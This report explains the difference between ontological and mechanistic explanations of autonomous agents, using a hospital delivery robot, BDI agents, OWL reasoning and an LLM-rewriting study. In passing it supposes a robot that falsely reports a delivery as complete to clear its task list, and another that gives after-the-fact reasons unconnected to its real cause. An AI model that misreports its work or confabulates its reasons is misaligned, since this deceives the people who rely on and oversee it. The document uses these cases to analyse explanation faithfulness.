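# Ontological and mechanistic explanations of autonomous agents, and how agents can be built to give them

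## The two kinds of explanation and how they differ

An autonomous agent is a machine or computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, planetary rovers, warehouse robots and programs that write software for a user. The people around an agent therefore often have to ask why it did something, as when a passenger's car stops or an engineer is looking for a fault. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give them answers.

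An ontological explanation accounts for behaviour in terms of the kinds, properties, relations and roles of the things involved, and what follows from these. A mechanistic explanation accounts for behaviour in terms of the parts, activities and order of steps that produced it. The same behaviour can have both kinds of explanation. If a driverless car brakes sharply, for example, an ontological explanation might be that the vehicle ahead is a school bus with its lights flashing, and that traffic has to stop for a school bus in that state. A mechanistic explanation might be that the camera registered a flashing light, a classifier labelled the object, and the planning software cut the target speed to zero.

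Researchers use both terms, and several draw similar distinctions, but no established work seems to contrast "ontological" and "mechanistic" explanations of agents by those names. The definitions just given are therefore stipulations, although each has a history.

### Ontologies and mechanisms

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, but in computing, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, from which a program can draw inferences. *Semantics, Ontology and Explanation* (Guizzardi and Guarino, 2023) defines an ontology as "a specific theory about the kinds of entities and their ties" that a given description of reality assumes to exist.

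Guizzardi and Guarino use the Amsterdam subway map as an example. Anyone who reads the map has to accept that there are lines, that lines have directions and consist of stations, and that some lines meet. A traveller going from Sloterdijk to De Pijp should take line 50 towards Gein and change at Zuid to line 52 going north. This route works because Sloterdijk is on line 50, De Pijp is on line 52, and the two lines share a station at Zuid. That explanation would be correct even if no trains were moving, because it depends only on the lines, the stations and their relations. Guizzardi and Guarino call these truthmakers, meaning the entities that make a description true.

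The inferences can produce facts that nobody wrote down. Whoever governs a unit of an organisation also governs its parts, and because a part of a part is itself a part, this holds at every level below. A program with this rule and a list of departments can work out who is responsible for a ward.

A list of category names is not enough for this, however. Guizzardi and Guarino also discuss a simple database-style diagram that links healthcare providers to the people they treat. The diagram doesn't show whether a person with several providers is having one treatment or several, or whether at the same time or one after another. It also contains nothing to explain why patients in a more serious condition take precedence. It may work well for storing records, but to explain anything it needs what they call ontological unpacking, which means making explicit what has to exist, and in what relations,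 for the statements in the diagram to be true.

The philosopher T. Y. Cao, whom Guizzardi and Guarino quote, used the phrase "ontological explanation" before they did. Cao argues that scientific understanding comes from finding the primary entities in a domain and their properties, and that mathematical formalisms and universal laws matter only when they have such a basis. Guizzardi and Guarino share some of this view but have a more modest aim. They want to uncover what people assume to exist when they describe things, without claiming to reveal the ultimate structure of the world. This aim suits agents better, because a robot that works in a hospital needs the categories that the staff use, such as wards, visitors and corridors, and has little use for those of fundamental physics.

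In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts that do things, arranged so that together they produce some behaviour. The arrangement matters as much as the parts, since a heap of cogs does not keep time as a clock does. A mechanistic explanation can describe the parts of a system and what each contributes, or the earlier events that led to something. Both kinds can apply to an artificial agent. For example, an answer to "Why did the robot turn left?" can describe the steps inside its planner on that occasion, or how an engineer came to write the planner that way.

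Someone can predict a behaviour without knowing its mechanism. A sailor can forecast a storm from a falling barometer, even though the barometer does not cause the storm. Similarly, a nurse who has noticed that a robot always avoids the main corridor at noon can predict this behaviour quite well without knowing what causes it.

Ontological and mechanistic explanations both go beyond correlation. *Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, credits the psychologist Kenneth Craik, writing in 1943, with distinguishing causal from statistical explanation. Causal explanation draws on a formal model of the world, which the paper identifies with what others later called an ontology, while statistical explanation points to uninterpreted relations among observable things. Craik's world model included causes, and so do many ontologies, which can contain statements about kinds of things,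 such as "wet floors cause falls". An explanation becomes mechanistic when it claims that particular causes operated on a particular occasion, through particular steps, so mentioning a cause is not enough.

### A robot with two routes

The following example is invented, and simple enough to work by hand. A delivery robot has to carry medicine to a hospital ward. It picks the route with the lowest cost, where

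cost = minutes + 0.5 × people expected on the way.

Route A takes 4 minutes and the robot expects 6 people on it, so the cost is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. Route B takes 6 minutes and the robot expects nobody, so the cost is 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 6. The robot takes route B. A nurse who knows that route A is quicker asks why.

An ontological explanation would be: "A and B are both routes to the ward, but A is a busy route, one with people on it, and B is a clear one. A busy route is a less suitable kind of route for a delivery robot." A mechanistic explanation would be: "The planner looked up the two routes, calculated a cost of 7 for A and 6 for B, compared the costs and passed B to the motor controller."

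The two explanations draw on some of the same facts and are usually both true, but either can be false while the other is true. If the hospital closed route A's corridor that morning and nobody was likely to be there, the ontological explanation is mistaken, because A is not a busy route. The mechanistic explanation may still be entirely correct, because the planner did calculate 7, from an out-of-date record. If instead the robot's battery was low and a rule sent it down route B to pass a charging point, before it had calculated any costs, the mechanistic explanation is false. The ontological explanation is still a true description of the two routes, but it has nothing to do with why the robot took route B.

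That last case concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the behaviour. An unfaithful mechanistic explanation is false, but an ontological explanation can be true without being faithful. A listener who checks such an explanation against the hospital will find it correct and may trust it for that reason. An ontological explanation is faithful only if the agent's choice depended on the kinds and properties it cites.

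Much of the worry about explainable AI (XAI) concerns faithfulness. Nirenburg and colleagues complain that XAI researchers have redefined "explanation" to include rationales that an algorithm constructs after the fact, and that may have no causal connection to the prediction they are supposed to explain. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) raises the same problem for neural networks, where a plausible explanation can be a confabulation that corresponds to nothing inside the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, argues that one can define faithfulness properly, as a measure of how well an explanation fits the model.

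Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the "straightforward explanation" of a neural network, which is the complete record of its computation on a given input. This record is accurate, but it is as complicated as the network itself, so hardly anyone would learn anything from it.

An agent can report its past faithfully only if some record of it exists. An execution trace is a time-ordered record of what an agent perceived, believed, selected and did. The explainer is the component that turns such records, or a model of the domain, into an explanation. The listener's mental model is a working idea of how the system behaves and why, which the listener uses to predict it. In the example, the nurse's mental model was that the robot takes the quickest route, so its choice of B surprised her.

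Her question amounted to "why B rather than A?", and an answer to such a question is a contrastive explanation. The explainer might also offer a counterfactual, a statement of what the agent would have done had something been different: with only two people expected on route A, its cost would have been 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and the robot would have taken it. Both ontological and mechanistic explanations can take either form. In a medical example from Nirenburg and colleagues, a doctor can tell a patient that an iron deficiency is making her tired, or that she would not be so tired had she kept taking her iron supplement. The same physiology underlies both statements.

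### Neighbouring distinctions

Other researchers who use the word "mechanistic" usually contrast it with something other than "ontological". Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) studied how people explain the behaviour of autonomous vehicles, and sorted the explanations into mechanistic, counterfactual and teleological ones. A teleological explanation gives the goal or purpose that the behaviour serves, as in "it slowed down in order to let the cyclist in." *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) places explanations on two scales, one from mechanistic to social and the other from particular to general. The second scale does not separate ontological from mechanistic explanations, since an ontological explanation can be particular (this corridor is busy today) or general (corridors next to waiting rooms are generally busy). Noble, in *Mechanistic and ecological explanations in agent-based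 models of cognition*, maintains that synthetic agents need both mechanistic and "ecological" explanation, by which he means explanation at the level of the whole agent.

The word "ontological" tends to appear in work that combines ontologies with causes. Besnard, Cordier and Moinard (2010), in *Ontology-based inference for causal explanation*, point out that going from a causal statement to an explanation is generally not immediate, even though it looks so in the step from "fire causes smoke" to "fire explains the smoke", and they set out formal rules for it. The rules take causal statements together with an IS-A hierarchy, a simple ontology that records which kinds fall under which others. For example, a program that has the statement "people in a corridor cause delays" and a report of nurses in the corridor cannot connect the two without the further statement that a nurse is a person.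 *Arguments using ontological and causal knowledge* (2014) develops the same approach and keeps causality, ontology and explanation strictly separate, with explanations derived from causal and ontological links together. This is closely related to the present distinction, but it separates the parts from which an explanation is built, whereas "ontological" and "mechanistic" here refer to kinds of complete explanation.

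*On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* quotes a definition that is perhaps the closest match to the pairing of ontological and mechanistic explanations. It describes systems that can explain "the mechanistic functioning of the AI system and the knowledge used". This wording assumes that the system did use the knowledge, and so that the explanation is faithful in the sense above.

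*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) uses the label "ontology-based explanations" for a method in which a robot compares its plans in pairs and draws the content of its explanation from an ontology. The label refers to the source of the content, which is different from what "ontological" means in this report. An explanation can use an ontology's vocabulary throughout and still be mechanistic. For example, Nirenburg and colleagues built a system in which two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, look for a man's lost keys. The robots represent everything they know and infer in a language made of ontological concepts. When the request arrives, the ground vehicle puts a joint activity on its agenda and checks the preconditions of its search plan. It has the type of object but not a description of the keys or the place where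 the man last saw them, so it asks him for each in turn. An explanation that recounts these steps in order is mechanistic, even though every term in it comes from an ontology.

### Newell's two levels

Computer scientists have drawn a similar distinction for decades. In *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) proposed that one can describe a computer system at a level above its program. A knowledge-level description contains the agent's knowledge and goals, and a single law connecting them to action. Under this law, the principle of rationality, the agent uses what it knows to attain its goals. The symbol level, below the knowledge level, contains the data structures and algorithms the program uses to do this.

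At the knowledge level, the delivery robot knows how long each route takes and how many people to expect, and its goal is a low-cost delivery. By the principle of rationality, it takes route B. At the symbol level, the robot has a list of two routes, a loop that totals the cost of each, and a comparison of the totals. If another programmer replaced the loop with a search that abandons a route as soon as its running total passes the lowest total so far, only the symbol-level description would change.

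Dietterich used this independence to classify learning systems in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. A system learns at the knowledge level if its knowledge-level description changes over time. A robot that stores old route calculations to answer faster becomes more efficient but does not learn at the knowledge level. It would learn at that level if it found from experience that visitors fill route A every afternoon.

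A symbol-level account is fairly clearly mechanistic. Mechanistic explanation also extends below the symbol level, however, because a robot has motors and wheels, and sometimes a delivery is late because a wheel slipped.

The knowledge level corresponds less closely to ontological explanation. Both concern the world in which the agent acts, while the symbol level concerns the agent's internal workings. But a knowledge-level description always includes the agent's knowledge and goals, whereas an ontological explanation can be about only corridors and people. A knowledge-level description could be seen as a set of ordinary facts about the hospital, each preceded by "the robot knows that", plus a goal. The prefix made a practical difference in the case of the closed corridor, where "A is a busy route" was false, but "the robot's information was that A is a busy route" was true and explained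 the choice.

Ontological and knowledge-level explanations also differ in how they get from premises to action. An ontological explanation infers consequences from kinds and relations, while a knowledge-level explanation relies on the agent being rational. Dietterich counts a system as predictable at the knowledge level only if the principle of rationality can predict its behaviour, and some systems do not meet this condition. If a bug made the robot's planner leave out the number of people, its costs would be 4 and 6 and it would take route A. The robot's knowledge and goals would not explain that choice, so one would have to examine the symbol level to find the fault.

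### Hooker's dual explanation

Another older distinction comes from the philosophy of action. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) defines autonomous behaviour as behaviour that one can explain both as the result of a biological or electronic mechanism and as the outcome of deliberation, in which the agent had reasons. A mosquito bite has only the first kind of explanation, since it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito deliberated about its hunger. A hiccup also has only the first kind, because it has gastric causes but nobody hiccups for a reason. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both kinds, because it has neurological causes and also a rationale, perhaps a poor one, that one can fairly attribute to the person.

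Hooker applies this to a household robot whose owner knows its program thoroughly and could, with enough time and computing power, deduce everything it will do. One day it leaves the dishes unwashed. Asked why, it replies that its joints are beginning to rust and that washing dishes would make this worse. Asked how it knows about the rust, it says a mechanic found the problem at a check-up and advised it to keep away from water. If exchanges like this are routine, Hooker argues, the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent. He thinks an explanation by reasons still holds when a full mechanistic explanation is available. Daniel Dennett, on Hooker's reading, instead attributes freedom to humans because their behaviour has become too complex to explain in any other way.

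Hooker's first explanation is plainly the mechanistic one, but his second is not in general ontological. "A is a busy route" can be part of a reason for taking route B, but it becomes the robot's reason only when we attribute to the robot some deliberation in which that fact counted. Hooker's standard for reasons is also unusually strict. He holds that reasons must be coherent to explain an action, and that unethical reasons are incoherent. Someone who lies for convenience, he argues, in effect adopts a policy of lying for everyone in the same position, and under that policy nobody would believe the lie. It follows that unethical behaviour is not action and cannot be explained by reasons. Whatever its merits in ethics, this result is awkward for anyone who has to explain what an agent did, because the behaviour that most needs explaining may well be wrong. Suppose a robot reports a delivery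 as complete to clear its task list, with the medicine still on board. We can readily explain what it did by its goal and its information.

The robot's replies about the rust also may not reflect what caused it to leave the dishes unwashed. Suppose a software fault had deleted the dishes from the robot's schedule, and a separate component, when asked, searched its records for anything that would make sense of the omission. The owner would hear the same replies. Hooker does require that it be reasonable to attribute the reasons to the robot, and it would no longer be reasonable once the owner found the fault. But the owner could not detect the fault from the conversation alone.

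### Where beliefs and goals belong

Newell's concept of knowledge and Hooker's concept of reasons both lead to a kind of explanation that people use constantly, such as "The robot took route B because it believed there were six people on route A and wanted to keep the cost down." The literature does not settle whether such explanations are ontological or mechanistic, because it does not use this pair of terms. What follows is an argument about where they fit best.

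On its face, the sentence is ontological. It presents the robot as the kind of thing that has beliefs and goals, and explains its behaviour by what things of that kind do. Whether it is also mechanistic depends on how the robot works.

A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is programmed with explicit beliefs, goals (its desires) and plans it has committed to (its intentions). If the delivery robot is a BDI agent, its memory contains one entry that records six people on route A and another that records the goal. If these entries led to the choice of B, the sentence about belief and goal describes a real causal sequence. The description is coarse, since it leaves out the weight of 0.5, the addition and the comparison, but it is still a mechanistic claim. It can be tested by changing the stored number from six to two, leaving everything else alone, and running the robot again. If the robot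 now takes route A, the entry made the difference.

Another robot could behave the same way but work differently inside. Its engineer has worked out the best route for every hour of the week and stored the results in a table. At ten o'clock the robot looks up the time, finds "B", and takes route B. A bystander can still say that it believed route A was busy, and will predict its behaviour correctly by thinking so. But this robot doesn't store a number of people, so there is no count to change from six to two. The belief is an ascription, a description that fits the behaviour from outside.

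"It took B because it believed A was busy" counts as a mechanistic explanation only if the belief and the goal are stored structures that produced the action. The BDI robot with a low battery also had an entry recording six people on route A, but that entry played no part in its choice. For that robot, the explanation would cite a belief it did hold but wrongly present it as the cause.

Goals need extra care because a purpose may belong to someone other than the agent. The hospital wants its robots to avoid disturbing patients, and presumably that is why an engineer put the number of people into the cost formula. The robot itself stores the formula but nothing about disturbance. "It took B to avoid disturbing patients" is therefore a fair teleological explanation of the design, but as an account of what happened in the robot that morning, it credits the robot with a goal that only the engineer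 had. "It took B to keep the cost down" is closer, and it would be literally correct for a BDI agent with that goal in its memory.

Some philosophers of mind would object that computational abilities, even complicated ones, do not call for a psychological explanation. They hold that computing and information processing can be explained at a level independent of psychology. An explanation at this level treats a Mars rover, and possibly an insect, as only a computing agent, without crediting it with a mind. Symbols inside such an agent can still refer to features of its surroundings, because they carry information about those features and the agent uses that information, but this falls short of full mental content.

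The objection is easy to answer on the mechanistic reading. We can replace "the robot believed there were six people on route A" with "the robot's memory held an entry for six people on route A" without changing the causal claim or its test. BDI programmers only ever used "belief" as the name of a data structure with a certain job.

The objection is more serious for the ontological reading, which explains the robot by categorizing it. If "the robot has beliefs" means that the robot belongs among the things with minds, the explanation puts it in the wrong category. The reading avoids the objection only if "belief" keeps its technical sense, in which case the robot belongs to the kind "systems that store and act on records of their surroundings". A listener may take "believed" in the everyday sense, so explainers have reason to use the word carefully.

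The case for ascribing a belief is weakest for the robot with the table, which has no stored belief. On the computational view, saying that the robot "believed" something adds nothing to the explanation "the table gave B for ten o'clock", although it may remain a convenient way to predict the robot. Noble, however, argues that mechanistic explanations cannot stand alone, and that explanation at the level of the agent does not come with "representational baggage". One can explain an agent by its dealings with its environment, on this view, without supposing that it contains inner representations. If that is right, the bystander may have noticed something real about how the robot fits into the hospital's traffic, but "believed" is a misleading word for it because it suggests a stored belief that the robot does not have.

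Newell would have objected for a different reason, since he took the levels of a computer system to be features of the system itself, not just a way of looking at it. An explainer does not have to settle this disagreement, as long as it is clear whether the agent stores beliefs and goals. If it does, one can check whether they caused the behavior. Otherwise, an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals should not be presented as a report of what happened inside the agent.

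### Ontic and ontological

The word "ontic" also causes confusion because it looks like "ontological". Philosophers of science call an explanation ontic when it refers to real entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the word this way in defining mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. They propose that a valid explanation in that field must be about the network itself, be falsifiable, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and be ontic, meaning that the entities it cites exist within the network.

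Two everyday examples illustrate the difference between the ontic and causal-mechanistic requirements. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" is an ontic explanation, since tungsten atoms are real, but it is not causal-mechanistic, because it gives no sequence of steps from the atoms to the weight. "The pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" gives a sequence of causes, but it is not ontic, because the aether does not exist.

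The tungsten explanation is also ontological, in the sense defined at the start, because it describes what the cube is made of and leaves the listener to work out the consequence. "Ontic" sets a standard that an explanation can meet or miss, while "ontological" describes an explanation's content. So a mechanistic explanation can also be ontic, and a good one should be. An ontological explanation can fail to be ontic, as when someone explains that the cube is hot because it is full of caloric, the fluid that chemists once took heat to be.

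An explanation of an agent can refer to entities in the world or inside the agent. "Route A is a busy route" refers to a real corridor and real people in the hospital, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement concerns entities inside the model. By that stricter standard, the explanation is ontic only if the robot contains something that stands for busy routes. A robot that stores only minutes and numbers of people may not, in which case "busy" would be the explainer's own summary of the number six.

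Philosophers also contrast "ontic" with "epistemic" in a longer-running dispute over whether scientific explanation should be constrained chiefly by the world or by what people know and how they represent it. Oleksowicz (2023) argues that scientific explanation has several dimensions, which do not amount to a clear-cut choice between ontic and epistemic. He maintains that explanations always depend on context and on the categories people bring to them, but can still be objective. An agent's ontology illustrates this. Someone decided that six people make a route busy, and another hospital might have chosen ten. Once someone has set the threshold, though, whether route A is busy is a matter of fact, and so is whether the robot's choice depended on that.

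## Building an agent that explains by what things are

Before the delivery robot can tell the nurse that route A is busy, someone has to give it a definition of "busy" and facts to apply it to. An ontology can hold both. Its axioms are general statements about kinds of things, and its facts are statements about particular things. A reasoner, a program that draws inferences, combines the two.

### From axioms to an explanation

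Suppose that route A runs through the main corridor and route B through a service corridor, and that the six people on route A are five visitors and a nurse. The ontology has three axioms:

1. Every visitor is a person.
2. Every nurse is a person.
3. Every route that passes through a place with a person in it is a busy route.

The robot's memory adds the facts of the case:

4. A is a route.
5. A passes through the main corridor.
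6. Visitor 1 is in the main corridor.

Five more facts like statement 6 cover the other visitors and the nurse.

Engineers often write such statements in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), whose logic has a compact notation. Axiom 1 becomes Visitor ⊑ Person, and axiom 3 becomes

Route ⊓ ∃passesThrough.(∃contains.Person) ⊑ BusyRoute.

The symbol ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "at least one". The line therefore means that any route that passes through at least one thing containing at least one person is a busy route. "Occupied route" would be an equally good name for the class, since one person is enough to put a route in it. A hospital that wanted a threshold of ten people would write that number into the axiom.

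The reasoner infers from statements 1 and 6 that visitor 1 is a person, so the main corridor has a person in it. A is a route through that corridor (statements 4 and 5), so the reasoner uses axiom 3 to conclude that A is a busy route, which nobody had entered as a statement.

A justification for a conclusion is a minimal set of axioms and facts from which it follows, meaning that if any one of them is removed, the rest are not enough. Statements 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 form a justification for "A is a busy route". It leaves out axiom 2 and everything else in the memory, such as the number of beds on the ward. This selection makes justifications useful, because a working ontology may contain thousands of axioms and a listener can take in only a few. An explainer can turn these five statements into "A is a busy route because it goes through the main corridor, and there are visitors there."

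A conclusion can have several justifications. Each of the five visitors provides one, and the nurse provides a sixth, which uses axiom 2 instead of axiom 1. A listener usually needs only one, but an engineer correcting a mistake needs all of them. Suppose the hospital has closed the main corridor, so all six facts about people in it are false. If the engineer deletes only the fact about visitor 1, five justifications remain, and the robot will keep classing A as busy until someone breaks those too.

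Missing axioms are harder to notice than false facts. If an engineer forgets axiom 2, the reasoner will never infer that a route is busy from a corridor full of nurses, and it will report no error, because the ontology is still consistent.

Missing facts have a similar effect. The robot cannot conclude that B is a clear route just because its memory records nobody in the service corridor. It needs an explicit statement that the corridor is empty, because ontology-based memories usually treat a missing statement as unknown rather than false, as Olivares Alarcos (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Foundations of ontology-based explainable robots*. This precaution is sensible, since an empty corridor and a broken sensor can leave the same gap in the memory.

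The inferences are also all deductive. Olivares Alarcos stresses that an ontology yields conclusions that are certain if its statements are true, but cannot form general hypotheses from experience or find the most reasonable explanation of an event. If a delivery takes twenty minutes, these axioms will not lead the robot to suspect a crowd. This kind of ontology also cannot represent what might be true, which is a problem here because the robot only expects people in the main corridor and does not know that anybody is there.

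### What has to exist for a record to be true

The robot's planner has a table row that lists route A, 4 minutes and 6 people, but no entries for individual visitors. The statement "Visitor 1 is in the main corridor" was invented to give axiom 3 something to apply to.

Guizzardi and Guarino's ontological unpacking applies to this kind of gap, and in their view, explaining a table or a diagram consists in unpacking it this way. A reader who does not know what "6 people" refers to cannot really know what the row means, and so cannot use it to explain anything. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* summarizes their position as a chain in which explanation presupposes semantics and semantics presupposes ontology.

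For "6 people" to be true, a forecast has to exist. Six people don't have to turn up, since the row could be a good estimate even on a morning when only four do. A forecast has relations to other things, namely the person or program that made it, the time it was made, the place and period it covers, and its basis, such as last month's visitor counts. The unpacked version of the row is something like "the forecast for the main corridor between ten and eleven, made on Monday from last month's counts, is six people".

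Unpacking the row solves the problem of representing what might be true, because the forecast certainly exists and gives six, whatever happens in the corridor. The explainer can also tell the nurse more. If it says "The forecast for route A is six people, but it dates from Monday", she can reply that the corridor closed on Tuesday, whereas the bare table row would give her nothing to correct. A rule could even do this check for her, by marking a forecast as out of date when the memory contains a later closure of the same corridor.

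The objection to unpacking is that it has no natural end. The visitor counts came from a sensor, the sensor has a location and an error rate, and so on. Olivares Alarcos calls a version of this the relevance problem. An inexperienced developer may try to represent everything the robot senses and end up with a huge volume of knowledge that nobody needs. A common remedy is to list in advance the questions that the ontology must be able to answer, which developers call competency questions. If "How old is the forecast?" is on the list, the ontology needs forecasts with dates, but it can omit the sensor's error rate if nobody will ask about it. However, a puzzled nurse may ask a question that nobody anticipated, and the ontology may be unable to answer it.

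### Comparing two routes

The nurse asked why the robot took B rather than A, so the explainer has to compare the routes as well as classify A. Olivares Alarcos developed an ontology for such comparisons. In the thesis's main example, a robot asked for a drink can bring tea or cola. Bringing tea takes 6 tasks and 27 seconds, with a plan cost of 27, while bringing cola takes 8 tasks and 59 seconds, with a plan cost of 59.

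The ontology gives every plan a cost, an expected duration and a number of tasks. For all three qualities, a lower value is better. The ontology keeps each quality separate from its value because OWL can express a relation between two things, such as the cost of bringing tea and the cost of bringing cola, but not between two plain numbers, such as that 27 is a better cost than 59. Rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language, therefore compare the two values and add the result to the memory as a relation between the qualities. They also add a relation between the plans, such as "is cheaper than".

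The delivery robot needs one extra quality, the number of people, and the design allows for such additions. The derivation then goes as follows:

- The duration of A is 4 and the duration of B is 6. Since 4 < 6, A has the better duration, and B is slower than A.
- The number of people on A is 6 and the number on B is 0. Since 0 < 6, B has the better number, and B is less crowded than A.

An explainer can join the two results into "B takes longer but has fewer people on it". The wording needs care because, in the thesis's ontology, a "longer" plan has more tasks and a "slower" plan takes more time. A listener who hears the robot call a plan "shorter" may well think it takes less time or covers less distance.

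The nurse still cannot tell from the comparison why B won. The thesis's rule ranks one plan above another only if every comparison between them favours it. Tea is better on all three qualities, so bringing tea is the better plan. B is better on people but worse on time, so the rule does not rank either plan above the other. As written, it would not rank B higher even if B were better on people and equal on time.

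Olivares Alarcos notes that an application can replace this rule with another, such as one that weights the qualities differently. The obvious choice for the delivery robot is the planner's cost formula, which makes B the better plan. But then the ontology and the planner each contain a copy of the formula, and somebody could change one copy without changing the other. If the weight in the ontology were changed from 0.5 to 0.2, the cost of A would be 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2, against 6 for B. The explainer would then rate A as the better route while the robot drove down B. It would be safer for both components to read the weight from one place.

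### From recorded runs to a readable explanation

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* builds these ideas into a complete method and tests it on a robot. Its first author also wrote the thesis. The robot and a person inspected a tray of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives, in a laboratory copy of an industrial task. The robot photographed each case and classified it as damaged or not. When its confidence was below a threshold, it left the case for the person to check. The researchers recorded 18 runs, all with the same person, and varied the threshold and the order of the person's actions.

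The first step extracts three properties of each run: the total time, the number of tasks (at least 12, and more when the person had to check a case again), and the cost, which the researchers defined as the number of times the robot was unsure.

In the second step, the method compares the runs and stores the results. It uses the thesis's rules to infer which runs were faster, cheaper and so on, and it adds a new classification of runs as typical or atypical. For each property, it finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the values and treats any value outside that range as atypical. For example, if five deliveries by the hospital robot took 4, 4, 5, 6 and 12 minutes, the range must contain at least four of the five values. The narrowest such range is 4 to 6 minutes, so the 12-minute delivery has an atypical duration. A run is typical only if all of its properties are typical.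 The results go into an episodic memory, a store of past experiences in which each statement is stored with the period for which it holds.

"Typical" can mislead someone who does not know this definition. With 18 runs, the range for each property has to include at least 13, so it can leave out up to 5. If the three properties left out different runs, as many as 15 of the 18 would be atypical. The classification also depends on which runs are in the memory, and the researchers deliberately varied the runs in this experiment.

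The third step uses an algorithm from the thesis to retrieve what the memory contains about two runs and put it into sentences. The algorithm first collects the relations directly between the two plans, such as "is cheaper than". At a second level of detail, it adds the things each plan is related to, such as its tasks and its cost, and at a third level it adds facts about those things. It then removes whatever the plans have in common. For example, the tea and cola plans both begin with finding the person who asked, so the algorithm leaves that task out. Finally, it groups related statements into sentences.

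Olivares Alarcos compared the algorithm with an earlier one that described each plan separately, using 15 pairs of plans from three standard planning problems. At the third level of detail, the new algorithm produced an average of 91 statements, down from 306. Hearing them would still take more than four minutes, compared with 13 for the earlier version. The text is also stilted, with phrases such as "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than".

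The fourth step is meant to fix the style by instructing a language model to make the text shorter and simpler while keeping its meaning. The model has 20 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a single graphics card. In the paper's example, the rewritten version has four plain sentences, which state that plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter and better than plan Y, give the three values for each plan, and call X typical and Y atypical.

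The 18 runs gave 153 pairs, and the researchers compared the text before and after rewriting for every pair at each level of detail. They measured readability with the Flesch score, which is higher for texts with shorter words and sentences, and used a similarity score to check whether the meaning had stayed the same.

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Flesch score before | Flesch score after | Similarity |
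|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 18.7 | 87 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 741.7 | 104.7 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,788.6 | 131.8 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

At the third level, the listening time fell from about 12 minutes to less than one. All the differences in length and readability were statistically significant except readability at the first level, where the original was already easy to read. The significance tests overstate the evidence somewhat because each run appears in 17 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, but this hardly matters given a 93% reduction in length.

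The evidence that the meaning survived is much weaker. The similarity score compares how often each word occurs in the two texts, excluding common words such as "the", and ignores word order. If a language model rewrote "The main corridor is quicker than the service corridor" with the two corridors swapped, the result would be false but would get a perfect score of 1, because it contains the same words. The accurate paraphrase "The service corridor is slower than the main corridor" would get only 0.86, because it replaces "quicker" with "slower". A score above 0.7 therefore shows that the texts share much of their vocabulary, but it doesn't rule out a reversed comparison.

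The researchers also read through the rewritten texts. A few contained bullet points, and in one clear failure the model cut 4,876 words to 941 that were even harder to read. The researchers reported no reversed comparisons, which is somewhat reassuring, but an informal reading of several hundred similar texts could easily miss one. It would be more reliable to extract each comparison from the rewritten text and check it against the memory, which contains the correct answer.

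Rewriting can also lose information without adding anything false. When the researchers asked the model to make its explanations even shorter, the average length at the third level fell from 121 words to 61, and the similarity score fell from 0.79 to 0.71. In the paper's example, the shorter version still describes plan X as typical but leaves out that Y was atypical, which may have been the one thing a supervisor needed to know.

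The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the explanations better, and they acknowledge that a user study would give a fuller picture. In their informal measurements, generating an explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which is acceptable for a report after the event but slow for a conversation.

### When the robot never used the inference

Even an explanation that is true and survives the rewording may be unfaithful. In the inspection experiment, the robot ran a behaviour tree, a branching program that selects the next action according to current conditions. The researchers compared the runs afterwards, from recordings. "Plan X was cheaper and faster than plan Y" can therefore be true of the two runs, but it cannot be why the robot carried out X, because the robot had not compared X with Y.

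The delivery robot has the same problem. Its planner adds up minutes and people without checking whether a route is classified as busy, so changing the definition of a busy route doesn't change the robot's choice. If an engineer raises the threshold in axiom 3 to ten people, A is no longer a busy route, and the explanation "A is a busy route" no longer applies. The robot still takes B, because the totals are still 7 for A and 6 for B.

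An engineer could instead build a planner that uses the ontology to look up which routes are busy and takes the quickest of the others. That robot would also take B. But if the threshold went up to ten, it would switch to A, which takes only 4 minutes, so "A is a busy route" is a faithful explanation of this robot's choice.

The drinks robot in Olivares Alarcos is supposed to work in this second way, by inferring that bringing tea is the better plan and then bringing tea. Some agent programming languages go further and let the ontology affect how an agent finds its plans. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes such an extension to AgentSpeak, a language for programming BDI agents. An AgentSpeak agent ordinarily responds to an event by looking for a plan whose trigger matches the event's description.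 With the extension, it can also use a plan written for a more general kind of event. A delivery robot with a plan for "a person is blocking the way" can use it when a nurse is blocking the way, because every nurse is a person (axiom 2). The axiom is then part of what made the robot stop, so if the robot explains that it stopped because a nurse is a person, it is describing an inference it actually used.

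### An ontology of the agent itself

An ontology can also describe the agent itself. Zuppiroli and colleagues built one for BDI agents. It has 22 classes, including belief, desire, intention, goal and plan, and 71 relations between them. They designed it around 18 competency questions, several of which are why-questions, such as which beliefs motivated a given desire.

Three of its axioms illustrate how it works. Nothing can belong to more than one of the categories belief, desire and intention. Every intention fulfils at least one desire and is supported by at least one belief. Every belief motivates at least one desire.

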